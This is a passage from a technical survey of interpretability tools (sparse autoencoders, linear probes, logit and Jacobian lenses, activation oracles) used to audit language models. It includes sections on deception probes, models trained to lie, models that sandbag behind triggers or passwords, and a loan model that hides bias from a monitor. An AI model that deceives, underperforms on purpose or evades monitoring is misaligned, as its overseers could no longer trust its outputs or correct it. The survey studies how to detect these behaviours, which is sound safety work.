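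The random encoder is therefore the better test of labels, and the trained SAE clearly did better than it. Only about 30% of the random-encoder latents scored above 0.7. But if that many latents with essentially random firing patterns can get a label that scores above 0.7, such a score is weak evidence that any single latent stands for anything.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. This counts against BatchTopK as a default, although TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma. The features were packed into only 100 dimensions, far more tightly than in a real model. Two random directions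 in 100 dimensions overlap by about 0.1, so with 20 features active the interference is nearly half as large as the signal. But the features were independent of each other, which should have made them easier to find.

The researchers present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They suggest that anyone training a new SAE also train the three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each test. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so the baselines would add about a day and a half.

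### Whether two training runs agree

If features are really in the model, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points should find the same ones. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, many latents from one SAE did not reappear in another. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement comes from the encoder, which estimates all the latent values in a single step. Training then adjusts the dictionary using those rough estimates.

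In a test on artificial data with known features, the encoder of a ReLU SAE with about 3,000 latents produced values that had a correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Keeping the same dictionary but calculating the best values for each activation separately raised the correlation to 0.98. This made almost no difference when the dictionary was badly wrong, as it was for the widest SAEs.

Their alternative, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the few dictionary entries and strengths that reconstruct it best, then corrects the strengths for shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty before updating the dictionary. It also penalises entries that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. On real activations from two language and two vision models, dictionaries from separate runs agreed 17.6% more than the average for six kinds of SAE, and the latent values agreed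 35.9% more. Searching for each activation takes more computation than one pass through an encoder, which matters when there are billions of activations.

Across the artificial datasets, methods whose runs agreed more with each other also came closer to the true features, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for latent values. Agreement is therefore a useful sign when the true features are unknown, though the artificial data were sums of a few active directions, which is the structure these methods assume. An outsider with two SAEs could also save work by labelling only the latents in one that closely match a latent in the other.

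Agreement between two SAEs can't reveal a problem in the recorded text, because both were trained on it. If that text is mostly programs that mention Tibet, both SAEs could make the same false link between Tibet and careless code. Catching the error would take a second recording that includes ordinary conversation about Tibet and careless code that mentions other places.

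## Training probes for a known kind of misbehaviour

Someone who already knows which misbehaviour to look for does not need an SAE. A probe requires only activations from examples sorted into two groups, such as vulnerable and safe programs from DeepSeek-R1. Collecting the examples is most of the work. When the system prompt mentioned the control system in Tibet, about 68 of CrowdStrike's 250 programs were vulnerable, so an outsider who wanted 200 vulnerable programs would have to generate roughly 735.

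### From sorted examples to a direction

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation (7,168 for R1), plus an offset. It scores an activation h by taking the dot product of h with the weight vector w and adding the offset b. A high score suggests misbehaviour. Researchers usually find w in one of two ways.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

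A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to minimise:

loss = average of [−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here y is 1 for a vulnerable program and 0 for a safe one, so the part in brackets is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term keeps the weights small, which matters because a probe usually has far more weights than examples. With 7,168 weights and 400 examples, some direction will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels were random, so only examples the probe did not train on can show whether it works.

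Those test examples should also come from different programming tasks than the training examples. Some kinds of program are easier to get wrong than others, so if the same tasks appear in both sets, the probe can score well just by recognising the task.

Difference of means, which AxBench used to make steering directions, also works for detection. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception probes, calls the result a mass-mean probe. Here w is the average activation on vulnerable programs minus the average on safe ones. This takes no training, but it ignores how much each position in the activation varies within a group. Suppose one position differs by 2 between the groups and typically varies by 5 within each group, while a second differs by 1 and varies by 0.2. Difference of means gives the first position twice the weight of the second, which leaves the groups only half a standard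 deviation apart. Using the second position alone would put them five standard deviations apart. Logistic regression can learn to favour the second position if it has enough examples. With very few, it may fit an accidental pattern, and difference of means is safer.

### One score for a whole reply

The probe scores every token, but an auditor wants one score for the whole program. The simplest options are to average the token scores, take the highest, or use only the last token's score.

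Suppose an R1 program has 500 tokens, and the probe gives 6 to each of the ten tokens in an unsafe database query and −1 to every other token. The average score is −0.86, close to the −1 of a safe program. The highest score is 6, which stands out, but a single stray token in a safe program could also score 6. Bloom and Cooney report in *White Box Control at UK AISI* that, in the AI Security Institute's tests, a text described a file as "incorrectly redacted" and a probe then responded to every later mention of that file.

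A more flexible method learns which tokens matter:

score = Σ aₜ (v · xₜ), where aₜ = e^(q·xₜ) / Σ e^(q·xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector v has the same role as w, and q sets how much each token counts. The weights aₜ are positive and add up to 1. This attention probe has twice as many parameters to learn, so it needs more examples.

Another option is to ask the model a question afterwards, such as "Did you lie?", and probe the activations at its short answer. This avoids pooling over a long text, but it assumes that the model's answer reflects what happened earlier.

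### Choosing the layer

The test for choosing which layer to record, which compares a classifier at each layer, also works for choosing a probe's layer. Researchers usually compare the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad example higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank bad examples below good ones.

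Choosing a probe's layer can go wrong if the examples used to choose it are too similar to the training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) retested eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. For most probes, the best layer on held-out training data was near the middle, but for two it was layer 4 or 5, where activations still mostly reflect the words themselves. When the researchers chose layers for those two probes using a separate set of role-play examples, as the probes' makers had done, they got layers 22 and 36.

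The choice among reasonable layers seems to matter little. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B for *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The choice between layers 20, 25 and 31 explained 2.7% of the variation in performance, while the wording of the instructions that produced the honest and deceptive examples explained 70.6%. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 5.8% and 71.0%. An outsider with limited time should spend it on the examples rather than on choosing a layer.

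### Setting the threshold

Turning a probe's scores into alarms requires a threshold. A common method is to run the probe on ordinary conversations and set the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it. Many researchers take these conversations from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers.

The practical effect of a 1% false-alarm rate depends on how common the misbehaviour is. Suppose an auditor scores 100,000 replies with a probe that catches 88% of bad ones, the rate Bloom and Cooney report for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B.

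| Bad replies | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8,800 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 880 | 990 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If r is the share of bad replies, t the share of them that the probe catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

Test sets often contain about as many bad examples as good ones, so a probe can do very well in a test and still produce mostly false alarms in use, when bad replies are rare. If one reply in 1,000 is bad, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%, or nine in 10,000 normal replies, for half of the alarms to be real. Setting a threshold that strict takes a lot of ordinary text because so few normal replies would exceed it.

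The probe is still useful in the 1-in-1,000 case, because it flags only 1,087 of the 100,000 replies, and these include most of the bad ones. A person or a stronger language model can then read the flagged replies.

A threshold set on ordinary conversation may also give a different false positive rate on the task of interest. Bloom and Cooney set theirs for 1% on Alpaca and got 2% on the task they studied. In the 1-in-1,000 case, that would halve the share of alarms that are real, to about 4%.

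### What probes cost on a very large model

Probes take far less storage and compute than SAEs. To train one on 400 short statements of 20 tokens each, an outsider would record 8,000 activations. For a model as wide as Kimi K2, these take up about 115 megabytes, compared with the 33 terabytes that Goodfire stored for its SAE. The training runs on a laptop. Scoring a token takes 7,168 multiplications, negligible next to running the model.

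So nearly all the compute goes into running the model. The AI Security Institute used vLLM-Lens to time three lie-detection probes on 371 role-play samples. On Kimi K2.5, the evaluation took 4 minutes 26 seconds on four machines with four H100 GPUs each, or about 1.2 GPU-hours. DeepSeek V3.2, which is the same size as R1, took 3 minutes 22 seconds on the same number of GPUs. At that speed, scoring the roughly 30,000 programs from CrowdStrike's experiment would take about four and a half hours, or longer if the programs are longer than the test samples.

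### Apollo Research's deception probes

The best-known probes for misbehaviour come from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described them in the 2025 paper *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which used Llama 3.3 70B.

The main probe is trained on short factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. Each statement appears twice as the model's reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with a dishonest person. The researchers insert the statement instead of having the model generate it, so the reply is identical both times and any difference in the activations has to come from the instruction.

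They then record the activation at each token of the reply and train a logistic regression to predict which instruction came before the reply. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the statement true or false. They want the probe to detect an intention to deceive, whatever the statement is about.

The probe was a direction learned from one-line facts, but it also worked on much more complicated deception. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. However, the probe sometimes responded to completely honest replies, and later researchers found that it often responds to fiction and role-play.

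### What happened in new settings

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies that the model wrote itself. The AUROC averaged 0.689 across the ten sets. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of something false. It was 0.374, worse than guessing, on one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they say when asked neutrally.

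The researchers then wrote 23 pairs of instructions, most of which targeted a specific type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The pair for lying under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697. Taking the best pair for each test gave an average of 0.797, but the researchers chose those pairs after seeing the results, which inflates the average. Probes trained on examples from the test set itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests. A linear probe can therefore separate each kind of deception when it has examples of that kind. It is less clear how much these high scores reflect deception rather than other patterns peculiar to each set.

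von Klinski and colleagues looked for such patterns directly. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who deny the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Apollo's main probe separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. However, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true one did not, so a probe could do this without responding to truth at all. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character instruction. The score fell to 0.438.

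In a second test, the model gets a sum, such as 7 + 6, and has to give its answer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this instruction by appearing in round brackets, "(13)", while a wrong answer appears in square brackets, "[11]". Apollo's probe scored 0.170, so it mostly rated the wrong answers as more honest than the right ones. It had plausibly learned to detect breaches of instructions, since models are trained to be honest and a lie breaks that rule. Most other probes failed the same way. Probes built from a single question and two answers scored only 0.549 and 0.196 even on the easier character test.

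The researchers trained their own probe on true and false statements about city locations, Spanish-to-English translations and the symbols of chemical elements, plus questions with a system prompt instructing the model to answer falsely. The training data includes both the true and the false answer to these questions, labelled by correctness, so following instructions no longer correlates with truth. The probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character instruction. The researchers designed the training data with these tests in mind, so the probe's perfect scores on the bracket test and two similar ones are weak evidence of how it would perform in new settings. On Gemma 4 31B, another probe passed all three of those tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the character test, so other misleading patterns must remain.

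There is also disagreement about what these scores should measure. The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a plain assistant, even when the model is playing a part. Someone looking for an intention to deceive could reasonably say that statements made in a role are not lies. The researchers chose the stricter definition because users would still receive the false information.

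#### Lies from training

Most of these experiments tell the model to lie, but misbehaviour in a downloaded model usually comes from its training. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, compares the two cases. On prompted lies from 31 open-weight models, detection was better for more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something, and checked each model's reasoning text to confirm that it knew what it was hiding. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, on which guessing scores 0.5. Detectors without access to the reasoning text fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models. Apollo's probe scored 0.52, and a probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" scored 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning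 scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models that admitted the secret there.

More powerful detectors also generalize poorly to types of lie they were not trained on. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained entire Gemma 3 models to classify replies as lies or not, using lies the models had told. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types of lie in the training data but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types. Detectors trained on other lies caught almost no sandbagging. Detectors did transfer between two similar cases, denying the ability to draw with text characters and playing chess badly on purpose.

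In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in a contest that NDIF co-organised, according to EleutherAI, a research group that took part.

#### Whether the labels are right

A probe can also score poorly because its labels are unreliable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning an attempt to make someone believe something false for a purpose. A model that seems deceptive may be playing a character, or an instruction may have changed what it treats as true, so that it is not contradicting itself. The behaviour may also be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead.

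Their example of a possible reflex is a model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Hopkins and colleagues ran into the same uncertainty. When they had GPT-5 check their labels, about a quarter changed.

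R1's vulnerable code may well be a reflex too. If CrowdStrike's guess is right, training led R1 to associate certain names with bad things in general, and R1 need not intend any harm when it writes the code. A deception probe could then be working correctly even if it flagged none of the vulnerable programs. A probe can be trained on vulnerable and safe programs without knowing whether R1 intends harm, but it can't be used to find that out either.

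### Detecting deliberate underperformance

In 2025 the AI Security Institute tried Apollo's method on sandbagging. Bloom and Cooney describe the results as preliminary. The researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a very weak model while answering mostly multiple-choice questions. They counted an answer as sandbagging if the model got the question right without that instruction and wrong with it. They trained a probe on honest and dishonest statements, as Apollo had, and compared it with a language model that read the answers and any reasoning.

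The probe did very well, and the language model did poorly, especially on harder questions. The comparison somewhat favoured the probe. The researchers did not show the language model the instruction to underperform, but the activations at later tokens could still carry traces of it.

The next test used Llama 3.3 70B on a set of hacking exercises in which the model runs commands to find a hidden piece of text. The model solved 46% of the exercises normally and 26% when told to do badly. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.97 with average scores and 0.99 with highest scores, against 0.74 for the language model. With a threshold set on Alpaca, the probe caught 15 of the 17 sandbagging transcripts (88%). Because there were so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 99%.

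On simple multiple-choice questions, the 70B model's scores still separated the two groups perfectly, but the groups were much closer together than in the 8B model, and a threshold of zero no longer separated them. So an outsider can't take a threshold from one model and use it on another. The institute's short summary, *Why we're working on white box control*, reports that accuracy fell as models got larger and tasks more complex, partly because honest errors are more common on hard tasks.

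The probes did worse still on most of four 8B models that the researchers had trained to sandbag. Two of these models sandbagged only after a trigger phrase, and the other two sandbagged unless given a password. The probes worked well on a model trained to copy the prompted sandbagging after a trigger phrase, but did worse on the models that imitated a weaker model's genuine mistakes. Probes were fragile again in a later blinded exercise at the institute.

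#### Wrong answers or an intention to give them

Every example of sandbagging is a wrong answer under the researchers' definition. A probe that only detected wrong answers would therefore look like a good sandbagging detector, unless the comparison group contained plenty of honest mistakes.

Bloom and Cooney found that the probe responded when the model had failed many times and was writing code it probably expected to fail. Scores also rose when an honest reply explained why a wrong option was wrong. After talking to the 8B model while watching the scores, they suspected that the probe tracked a mixture of an intention to deceive and the presence of something incorrect.

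In the discussion below the post, a commenter suggested that the probe might instead be detecting the instruction to sandbag. One of the researchers replied that the instruction probably makes deliberate wrongness more relevant, which raises the scores. The commenter doubted that the researchers had enough evidence for this. The researcher conceded that they had not tested it, and proposed training the model to answer some questions honestly despite the instruction. If the probe still responded to those answers, it would be detecting the instruction.

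The same kind of control would help with R1, which sometimes wrote vulnerable code even without trigger words. An auditor could score both vulnerable and safe programs written under the neutral instruction and under the one that mentions Tibet. If the probe responds equally to vulnerable code under both instructions, it is detecting bad code. If it responds to everything written under the Tibet instruction, it is detecting the instruction. A response only to vulnerable code under the Tibet instruction would be the interesting case, though it would not by itself show intent.

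### Probes built on SAE latents

You can pass the activation through an SAE and train the probe on a few of the latents instead of on the activation. Researchers hoped that latents would represent separate concepts, so a probe using only a few would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, especially with little training data.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 sets of labelled texts, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. As in SAEBench's sparse probing test, they selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the two groups. They kept the top 16 or 128 instead of one, and trained a logistic regression on them. For comparison, they applied five ordinary methods to the raw activations, from plain logistic regression to small neural networks.

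For each set of texts, the researchers chose a method by its results on validation examples, then measured it on separate test examples. This avoids favouring SAEs by trying many and reporting only the best. They repeated the process with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, SAE probes were chosen for 14 of the 113 sets, and including them made the average test result slightly worse. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when there were few examples, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when many labels were deliberately wrong.

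They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent identified mentions of a living room with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

When the researchers took each latent's highest value over the whole text, SAE probes beat a plain last-token probe on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could also use the whole text, through attention pooling. The researchers think a weak comparison of this kind may explain Anthropic's earlier claim that SAE probes had a slight advantage.

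Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task closer to safety work. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful requests and tested them on requests disguised with tricks absent from training. A plain probe had an AUROC of 0.999. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training examples. About 20 latents could, but they did worse than the plain probe on the new tricks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed about half the gap.

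The team also trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which lowered AUROC on the new tricks by 0.04 to 0.05. The SAE had therefore discarded some of the relevant information. The team doesn't know whether the SAEs were poor or whether harmful intent is not a concept made of a few parts. It cut back its basic research on SAEs after these results, and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how it later came to prefer methods it can test on current models. The team also notes that Apollo tried SAE probes for deception and found that plain probes did better.

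The two groups used published SAEs for models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, so a better SAE might still change the result. But an outsider with labelled examples has little reason to train an SAE just to build a detector.

### Finding what nobody thought to label

A probe does not show whether its two groups of training examples also differ in some unintended way. SAEs are better at revealing such differences, because each latent is a separate pattern that someone can inspect.

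The Google DeepMind team first took its harmless requests from Alpaca and its harmful ones from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests. One of the SAE latents that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to treat questions as safe. The team doubts it would have noticed this without the SAE, except by reading the data. It used the latents to clean up the training examples, so the plain probe's near-perfect performance is partly due to an SAE.

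Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a set of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. The latent that best told them apart responded mainly to full stops, which worked because the ChatGPT texts ended with one more often. In a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and a vote among three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. But the researchers also found both problems with a plain probe, by looking at the texts it scored highest or at its disagreements with the labels.

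SAEs have the clearest advantage over probes when there are no labels. An auditor can't train a probe for a behaviour nobody has suspected, but can use an SAE to list the latents that are unusually active in some of a model's replies and read what they respond to. However, the SAE may not have a latent for the behaviour. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data mostly missed the rarer features.

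The SAE used to check the training examples can belong to a different model from the one under study. The Google DeepMind team points out that flaws in a set of texts are properties of the texts, so an SAE for a smaller model can reveal them. An outsider preparing a probe for R1 could run the vulnerable and safe programs through Gemma 2 with its published SAEs and look at the latents that differ most between the two groups. If these latents respond to program length or programming language, the examples need fixing before anyone uses GPU time on R1.

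## Lenses and models that describe activations in words

An SAE gives an auditor latents that still need labels, and a probe needs examples that are already sorted. Other tools turn an activation straight into words. Lenses, which take the fewest resources, use the model's own vocabulary and need little or no training. Language models that researchers train to describe activations in sentences take the most resources.

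### The logit lens

Applying a model's final step to the vectors of earlier layers, which shows how its predictions sharpen, is known as the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. The final step rescales a vector h, then multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W_U · norm(h)

The tokens with the highest scores are those the model would predict if its remaining layers added nothing. This method needs no training, because the unembedding matrix W_U comes with the weights.

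Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) tries the lens on the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To complete the sentence well, the model has to identify the animal as a spider and recall that spiders have eight legs. In the lower layers, the lens produces filler words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

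The lens is unreliable in early layers because the model's vectors are not yet in the form that W_U decodes. In this example, an auditor who looked only at layer 20 would have found no sign of the spider, although the model may already have identified it.

Storing the full output also takes a lot of space. *TriLens* (2026) calculates that keeping three full lists of scores for every layer of Llama 3 8B would take about 49 megabytes per token. Its program reduces each list to a single number that measures how spread out the predictions are. For a search, the ten highest-scoring tokens at each layer would usually be enough.

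### Trained lenses

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) adds a learned correction for each layer:

scores = W_U · norm(Lh + b)

L is a square matrix as wide as the model and b is an offset. Training adjusts both to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final predictions for the same token, so it needs no labeled data. The KL divergence is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

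This takes a lot of memory in large models. Llama 3.1 405B has vectors of 16,384 numbers, so each L has 268 million entries. Lenses at 126 points in the residual stream would need 33.8 billion, about half as many parameters as a 70B model. Training also has to hold two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text.

The software OmniLens, which Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduces both costs. It replaces the full matrix with a small change to the identity matrix, which by itself would leave h as it is:

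L = I + (α/r) · B · A

Here B is a 16,384 × r matrix, A is an r × 16,384 matrix, and α is a fixed scale. With r = 64, each lens has about 2.1 million parameters, and the 126 lenses have 266 million in total.

To save memory during training, OmniLens can compare only the tokens that the model considers likeliest. On GPT-2 Small, using the top 256 cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes and raised the last layer's KL divergence only from 0.043 to 0.054. The divergence rose more in early layers. With the top 512 tokens, it averaged 1.63 across the first four layers, compared with 1.02 for the full calculation. Using the 256 likeliest tokens and 256 randomly sampled ones, weighted to make up for those left out, reduced that average to 1.06 but took 8.2 gigabytes.

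Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, covering six places in each layer. On Llama 3.1 405B they ran only eight training steps, using 96 A100 GPUs. That run shows the program works at that size, but eight steps are far too few to produce a useful lens.

Training a lens is sometimes worth the effort. On the 70B model, Pettyjohn and colleagues used lenses to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads. On two sets of questions, the trained lenses reached AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.67, compared with 0.68 and 0.56 for the logit lens. But switching to a trained lens made little difference in an exploratory test in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which used a single training run.

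Training a lens to match the final prediction may also teach it to jump to the answer and skip the steps before it. On the web-spinning prompt, it might show "eight" early and never show "spider", the step an auditor would want to see.

A lens also doesn't show where to intervene. Pettyjohn and colleagues ranked parts of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by how much toxic language the lenses detected in each part, and again by how much toxicity fell when they changed that part. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.43. The lenses detected the least toxic language in the MLP outputs, but changing those outputs reduced toxicity the most.

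### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a lens that translates early vectors without training on the model's final predictions. It uses a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final vector would change if each number in an earlier vector changed slightly. The researchers average this table over many texts, and over the effects on the current token and all later ones:

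J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = W_U · norm(J · h)

This becomes the logit lens if J is the identity matrix. On the spider prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 through 24, well before it appeared in the logit lens. At layer 25 the top words shifted to "legs" and "claws".

Fitting J takes no labels but many backward passes, calculations that run from the output back through the layers. Each number in the final vector needs its own pass, but that pass covers all the earlier layers. A small number of texts can be enough. Hugging Face's *jspace-lenses* describes a lens for a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, fitted overnight on a laptop using 40 texts of at most 128 tokens. Fitting a lens for DeepSeek-R1 on 100 texts would take about 717,000 passes.

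Outsiders can often download a lens instead. Neuronpedia offers fitted lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B, and its website covers models from the Gemma, Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen families. Hugging Face's *jspace lenses* adds lenses for five models, including two versions of Gemma 4. The lens has to match the exact version of the model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied an instruction-tuned Gemma model and fitted a new lens on 100 texts after finding that Neuronpedia's came from the base version.

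Averaging is the lens's main weakness. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them, and illustrates this on four open models. Suppose a change at layer 20 makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the rest. The average is zero, so the lens shows no effect. Many public lenses average over Wikipedia text, so an effect that occurs only when R1 writes code for Tibet could easily disappear.

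The lens also reads out single tokens, so it has no entry for a phrase such as "supply-chain attack". *Silent Dissent* handles this by searching for the first token of each important word. Much of an activation may also concern things the model is not about to say. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reports that in Claude's middle layers, combinations of about 25 lens directions explained at most about 10% more of the variance than random directions did.

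Changing the activation tests whether the model uses what the lens shows. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Swapping France for China changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. In a systematic test, though, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the right new answer, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Results on open models are mixed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result, even though its author had first confirmed that the code matched the logit lens exactly when J was the identity. GPT-2 is much smaller than Claude, so the failure may be due to the model rather than the method.

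### Activation oracles

Lenses produce lists of words, while an activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations in full sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study with LoRA.

The question goes into an ordinary prompt, with a question mark holding the place of each activation. For three activations from layer 18, the prompt might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds one recorded activation v to the oracle's own vector h at each question mark:

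h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This gives v the same length as h, so unusually long activations don't overwhelm the rest of the prompt. The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a hidden system prompt, such as what tone it told the model to use, from activations recorded during the conversation
- yes-or-no questions about texts that people had already classified, for example by sentiment or truth
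- predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones, which needs no labels and can use any text

Training an oracle took 10 hours of H100 time for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours of H200 time for Llama 3.3 70B. The team published oracles for these models and for Gemma 2 9B. An oracle trained on the original model can also read activations from fine-tuned versions of that model. To test this, the team fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. On the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained copy.

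#### Catching invented answers

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess, because their training didn't teach them to express doubt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, add that answers can be too vague to check. An oracle can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason, by reconstructing the original text from the activation and reasoning from that text. Given R1's activations at "Tibet", it might recover the words "control system based in Tibet" and answer as any language model would after reading them.

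Asking the oracle the same question several times catches many made-up answers. Bauer and colleagues tested this on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. A single answer from the oracle named the word 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Agreement can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time, so an auditor should also ask the same question about activations from unrelated texts. If the answer stays the same, it comes from the question rather than the activations.

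Yes-or-no questions need a different check because oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement with the user), one oracle's answers were right exactly half the time, but comparing the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the sycophantic cases from the others with an AUROC of 0.83.

Giving the oracle more activations also helps. Bauer and colleagues asked it why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when given only the last token's activation and 2.10 when given the last 50, which was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it answered from the full text.

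The biggest improvement came from better training questions. Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's reasoning into two parts and write questions about the second part that might be answerable from the first part's activations but not from its text. These questions, along with reading five neighbouring layers and other changes, raised the oracles' score on the team's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The oracles still often invented answers.

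### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's training examples need known answers. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid this by using the same test as an SAE, which is whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, gets an activation h and writes a short explanation z. The second, the reconstructor, gets only z and has to produce the original vector:

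loss = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours those that let the reconstructor recover h most accurately.

The loss doesn't require readable text, and in early experiments some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be considering at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this builds unknown biases into the explanations. After this stage the autoencoders explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60–80%.

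For Gemma 3 27B, the second stage took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. The verbalizer is also slow to use, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 2,000-token program written by R1 would produce about a million tokens.

Anthropic released the training code and several trained autoencoders. A comment in instagraham's Hacker News discussion, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, says they are for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. People can try some of them on Neuronpedia without a GPU.

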